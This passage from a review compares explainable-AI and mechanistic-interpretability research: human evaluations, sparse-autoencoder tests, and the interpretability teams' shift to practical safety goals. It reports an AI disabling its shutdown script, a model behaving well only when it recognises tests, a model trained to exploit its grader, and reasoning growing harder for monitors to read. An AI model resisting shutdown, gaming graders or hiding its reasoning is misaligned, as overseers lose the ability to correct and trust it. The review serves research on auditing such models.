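|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts doing real work | Do radiologists make fewer errors with the map? | Do auditors find a model's faults sooner with the circuit? |
| Human-grounded | Laypeople doing a simplified task | Can people predict the classifier's answer from the map? | Can people predict when GPT-2 will pick the wrong name? |
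| Functionally grounded | Nobody | Deletion score | Share of the model's performance that the circuit recovers |

Doshi-Velez and Kim accepted the bottom level mainly as a substitute when experiments with people had already validated that kind of explanation, or when such experiments would be premature or unethical. DARPA planned its evaluations at the upper levels. Most measures that researchers in either tradition now use belong at the bottom level, and few of those researchers have checked whether a better score helps anyone.

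### Who uses the explanations

XAI researchers have usually aimed to explain models to people who did not build them, such as doctors or rejected loan applicants, and Berkouk and colleagues trace much of the field's growth to outside demands for such explanations. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in the case of an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract because of an automated credit score. It ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the procedure had used the personal data, and that a complex formula or algorithm would not be enough. Explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough.

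The AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part a high-risk AI system played in a decision that seriously affects someone. This right was originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

Neither law requires a description of the model's mechanism. A diagram of attention heads would help the Austrian customer no more than the formula would. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP scores do not reliably show how a change in the data would affect the output. Running the model again with the changed data would show this.

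MI researchers mostly explain models to the people who develop or audit them, but developers are heavy users of XAI as well. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with people at organisations that use machine learning, and found that most explanations went to the engineers who built the models, not to the people the models affected. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. About 53% had wanted to debug a model and 59% to increase trust, while only 9% (three people) mentioned complying with regulations. The two traditions have the same users for debugging, at least, so someone could compare their tools on the same task.

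### How often researchers test explanations on people

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to find 18,254 XAI papers. They searched the titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human feedback", and read the 253 papers that matched. Sixteen were off topic, 109 had not tested their explanations on people, and 128 had. Those 128 are 0.7% of the whole collection.

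The true share is almost certainly higher, because Suh and colleagues did not read the other 18,001 papers. Their search terms also left out "user study", a very common name for this kind of experiment. They point out that even if they had missed nine out of ten studies, the share would be only 7%. Moshkovitz and colleagues found a share of 11% among 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences. They had a language model answer questions about each paper, and its answers matched their own in 88% of a sample of 25. Their collection is more relevant to the comparison with MI, since 19% of its papers concerned MI and 18% feature attribution. An earlier review of 300 conference papers, which Suh and colleagues cite, found that one in five evaluated explanations with users. The three figures differ partly because the collections differ, but all are low for a field meant to provide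 people with explanations.

Many of the existing studies are weak. Suh and colleagues found that 13 of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Some asked participants little more than whether they thought the method was explainable, which measures plausibility.

Better experiments have given XAI researchers reason to worry that explanations can mislead users. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) tested several ways of explaining image classifiers, including Grad-CAM, with nearly 1,000 participants. The explanations made people more likely to trust predictions, even wrong ones, and gave them too little help in telling right predictions from wrong ones. A radiologist who used such explanations might become more confident without becoming more accurate.

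### Sparse autoencoders at work

MI researchers have also tested usefulness by applying a tool to a practical task and comparing it with simpler tools. They have done this most often with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). These tests assess whether SAEs are worth using at all, whereas the benchmark controls described earlier checked whether SAE scores reflect what a model has learned.

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on detecting prompts from users with harmful intentions. Some of the prompts were unlike those in the training data, such as attempts to trick the model into dropping its safeguards. The researchers had expected a detector built from a few readable SAE features to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would rely on the concept of harm and less on incidental patterns in the training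 data.

An ordinary linear probe on the model's activations was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts, while detectors built on SAE features did worse. A detector that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. One that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts, and training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. This probe did worse than the one trained on the original activations, so the SAE must have been losing information that mattered for the task.

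*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) covered many more concepts, in two sizes of the model Gemma-2. One task was to detect whether a text contains a given concept, scored by AUROC. The other was to steer the model so that it would bring the concept into its answer to an unrelated request. A language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instructions and being fluent. The total was the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a zero on any one made the total zero. "Difference in means" finds a concept's direction by subtracting the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it.

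| Method | Detection (chance is 0.5) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Difference in means | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its description | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.92 | 0.16 |

Prompting won easily at steering. For detection, the third and fourth rows suggest that much of the SAE's poor performance came from the feature descriptions. A suitable feature often existed, but researchers could not find it by its label. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) found a similar problem with steering. Features that respond to a concept are often different from features that make the model write about it, and keeping only the second kind raised steering scores two- to threefold. So AxBench is strong evidence against choosing SAE features by their descriptions, but weaker evidence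 against the features themselves.

SAEs looked better when researchers did not know what they were looking for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting supposed flaws in the system that graded its answers. Four teams who did not know the goal then had three days to find it. Three teams could use the model's weights, its training data and SAEs, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and failed. The exercise comes close to Doshi-Velez and Kim's top level because the teams did roughly what auditors would do in a real audit. But only four teams took part, and the training data may have helped the successful teams more than the SAEs did.

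A later test separates these better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description, rewarding the pair for accurate rebuilding. AI agents then used this tool to investigate a deliberately misaligned model in a fully automated auditing benchmark. They outperformed agents without the tool and could succeed without seeing the training data.

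### The change of course at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

By the summer of 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, had given up hope of completely reverse-engineering models. The summary of an interview he recorded with Rob Wiblin that July suggests a more modest target of picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and using other methods to fill the gaps. On 1 December, Nanda and seven colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the whole team had changed direction.

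They were disappointed by how little progress anyone had made towards full reverse engineering. They thought they had measured the wrong thing in their own year of SAE research. They had worked to reduce SAEs' error in reproducing activations, but could not say what a smaller error would let anyone do. Experiments on practical tasks had taught them much more. They still rated SAEs highly for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but they stopped prioritizing SAE research because the field was putting more effort into it than the results justified.

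In their new method, researchers choose a goal that matters for the safety of future AI systems, then find a "proxy task" they can do with today's models that gives objective evidence of progress towards that goal. They should try the simplest techniques first, including reading what the model writes. In one case, the team wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. They read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and guessed that it was confused about whether finishing its maths problems took priority. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they didn't need to look inside the network.

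The main success that Google DeepMind's team cites did involve a model's internals. Anthropic's tests had found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, apparently because the model recognised that it was being tested. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic derived a steering vector for this recognition from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple vector, and the researchers did not need a full account of how the model recognises tests. The result still calls for caution because changing activations can have side effects. Google DeepMind's team acknowledges this problem, and reports that several other vectors also stopped the model from mentioning tests without producing the misaligned behaviour.

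Under the new approach, GPT-2 small is no longer a good place to start. Google DeepMind's team thinks such models differ so much from the most capable ones that findings about them may not carry over, and it asks anyone who studies them for a stronger justification. The Mary circuit might therefore be hard to defend as useful, although it is among the circuits from which researchers have learned the most about how to test an explanation.

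A year later Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that the team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It prioritises detecting misaligned intentions that a model does not put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

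The two teams reached similar priorities for different reasons. Google DeepMind's team had lost confidence in an ambitious programme and found that reading a model's written reasoning was often enough. Lindsey argues that this will soon stop being enough. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Lindsey also cites real incidents, including attacks by AI systems on other people's computers, after which investigators needed to know what the model had been thinking. If this trend continues, reading the written reasoning, the simplest method on Google DeepMind's list, will become less useful, and tools that read activations will become more useful by comparison.

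### The same complaint from XAI researchers

Moshkovitz and colleagues reached a similar diagnosis from the other tradition. In a 2026 ICML paper, they argue that explanations of every kind, including feature attribution and SAEs, "rarely influence real-world workflows". Researchers produce an explanation, look at it and discard it. They attribute this to the field developing methods before defining its aims. Of the 617 papers, 77% proposed a new method, while only 11% formally defined what their explanations were meant to achieve.

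Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that while deep learning advanced through trial and error, with theory far behind, its researchers could see from their benchmarks that predictions were improving. Explanation researchers, they say, have no comparable sign of progress. Practitioners seem to lack one too. In the survey, 44% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and nearly a quarter had not tested faithfulness or had assumed it. The 24 people who used feature attribution used 16 different techniques between them, and people more often chose a method for its ease of use than for the research behind it.

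The same survey fits less well with the claim that explanations change little, because about 76% of the practitioners said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and cite research in which data scientists were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. Both points are plausible, but a survey of 34 people is also weak evidence for the paper's pessimism.

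The paper's most useful argument is that an explanation can be faithful without being useful. An applicant who learns that the bank would have approved her loan if she were ten years younger has a faithful explanation but can't act on it. A saliency map can correctly mark a lesion that the radiologist has already seen without helping with the diagnosis. The paper proposes treating automatic measures as hypotheses. Before relying on a deletion score, for example, researchers should show that maps with better scores help people do a particular task. If they do, the automatic measure can replace some of the expensive experiments with people, much as Doshi-Velez and Kim intended.

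Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt research on a model's internals from the usefulness standard when its main goal is scientific understanding. The exemption would presumably cover work on curve detectors, but it would not cover an SAE that someone offers as a safety tool.

### Proxies that stop working

A tool can succeed at today's task for a reason that will not last. Google DeepMind's own example is a lie detector that only catches a model when it writes something like "I should lie now". Suppose it catches 95% of lies with such an admission and 5% of the rest. If a model admits to 90% of its lies, the detector catches 86% of them:

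0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 5% = 86%

If a later model admits to only 20%, the detector catches 23%:

0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 5% = 23%

The detector is the same, and its earlier score was correct. But that score measured how often the first model admitted to lying, and someone who understood how the detector worked could have predicted the failure. Lindsey's evidence that newer models leave more of their reasoning unwritten makes this kind of failure a practical concern.

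Google DeepMind's team recommends looking for such gaps regularly and replacing a task once it no longer tracks the real goal. That advice is sound, but following it takes some understanding of why a method works, which success on the task does not provide. According to the same post, Lindsey's team works more loosely, exploring first and using objective tasks mainly to confirm what it has found. For instance, searching for the steering vector that made Claude misbehave most would have been a mistake, because the team wanted to learn how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test.

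In the comments on the post, Richard Ngo, who works on AI alignment, raised a sharper objection. He argued that asking how research will be useful within ten years steers people away from the most important science. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories, especially before they had developed them. Others answered that most progress comes from modest steps, and that curiosity without strategy had helped to create the dangers of AI. Newton and Darwin are also selected examples, because curious people who found nothing are mostly forgotten.

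*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, argues that studying a model's internals takes more work than testing its outputs, so if the two compete on the same tasks, the internal methods that survive will be those that raised a score, whether or not they produced any understanding. The post considers natural language autoencoders a failure by both standards, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description, and the describing model may invent thoughts that the other model never had. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so they checked their case studies with independent methods. The auditing results show that the descriptions are useful leads, but an auditor who wanted to cite one as evidence would still need the independent check.

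The pragmatic view leaves more room for research aimed at understanding than these critics suggest. Google DeepMind's team accepts any falsifiable prediction as a proxy task, provided that researchers can state the result without interpretability vocabulary. Showing that a vector made from prompts about testing changes how often a model resorts to blackmail is better evidence than showing that an SAE feature is "causally meaningful". By the team's rule, Wang and colleagues' prediction that repeating Mary's name would confuse GPT-2 counts as a success, even though nobody needed GPT-2 to get the name right. So pragmatists and their critics disagree mostly about how soon the predictions must concern something that matters.

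### Whether a mechanism can be small enough to use

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that the ambitious programme could produce anything a person can use, even with unlimited time. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that a terabyte-sized model may have no explanation short enough for a human to grasp. What people understand of weather and economies comes from higher-level patterns, not from following every molecule or purchase. They place saliency maps and SAEs in the same series of disappointments. They also cite a study of how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. The study took months, and its explanation held up only partly when the researchers replaced the answer labels A to D with random letters.

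In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, Hendrycks thanked Nanda for announcing the change openly and called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". He prefers to work from the top down, by finding and adjusting the directions in a model's activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty. He has a stake in this approach because he helped develop it, but the result with Claude Sonnet 4.5 supports him, since steering vectors adjust activations in this way.

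The most direct counterevidence is Cammarata's claim that people can interpret most neurons. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable at every size. Small versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. If language models behave similarly, making them larger need not make their parts harder to interpret. Larger models would still have more parts to interpret, however, and Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection is about the whole network.

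The objection is weaker against partial explanations. An auditor who wants to know whether a model has classified its input as a likely test does not need the rest of the terabyte, just as the Austrian customer did not need most of the credit-scoring formula. AI agents can also search a large mechanism and report the part that matters, as they did with natural language autoencoders. The person then depends on the agent's summary, and someone still has to establish that the summary is faithful to the mechanism.
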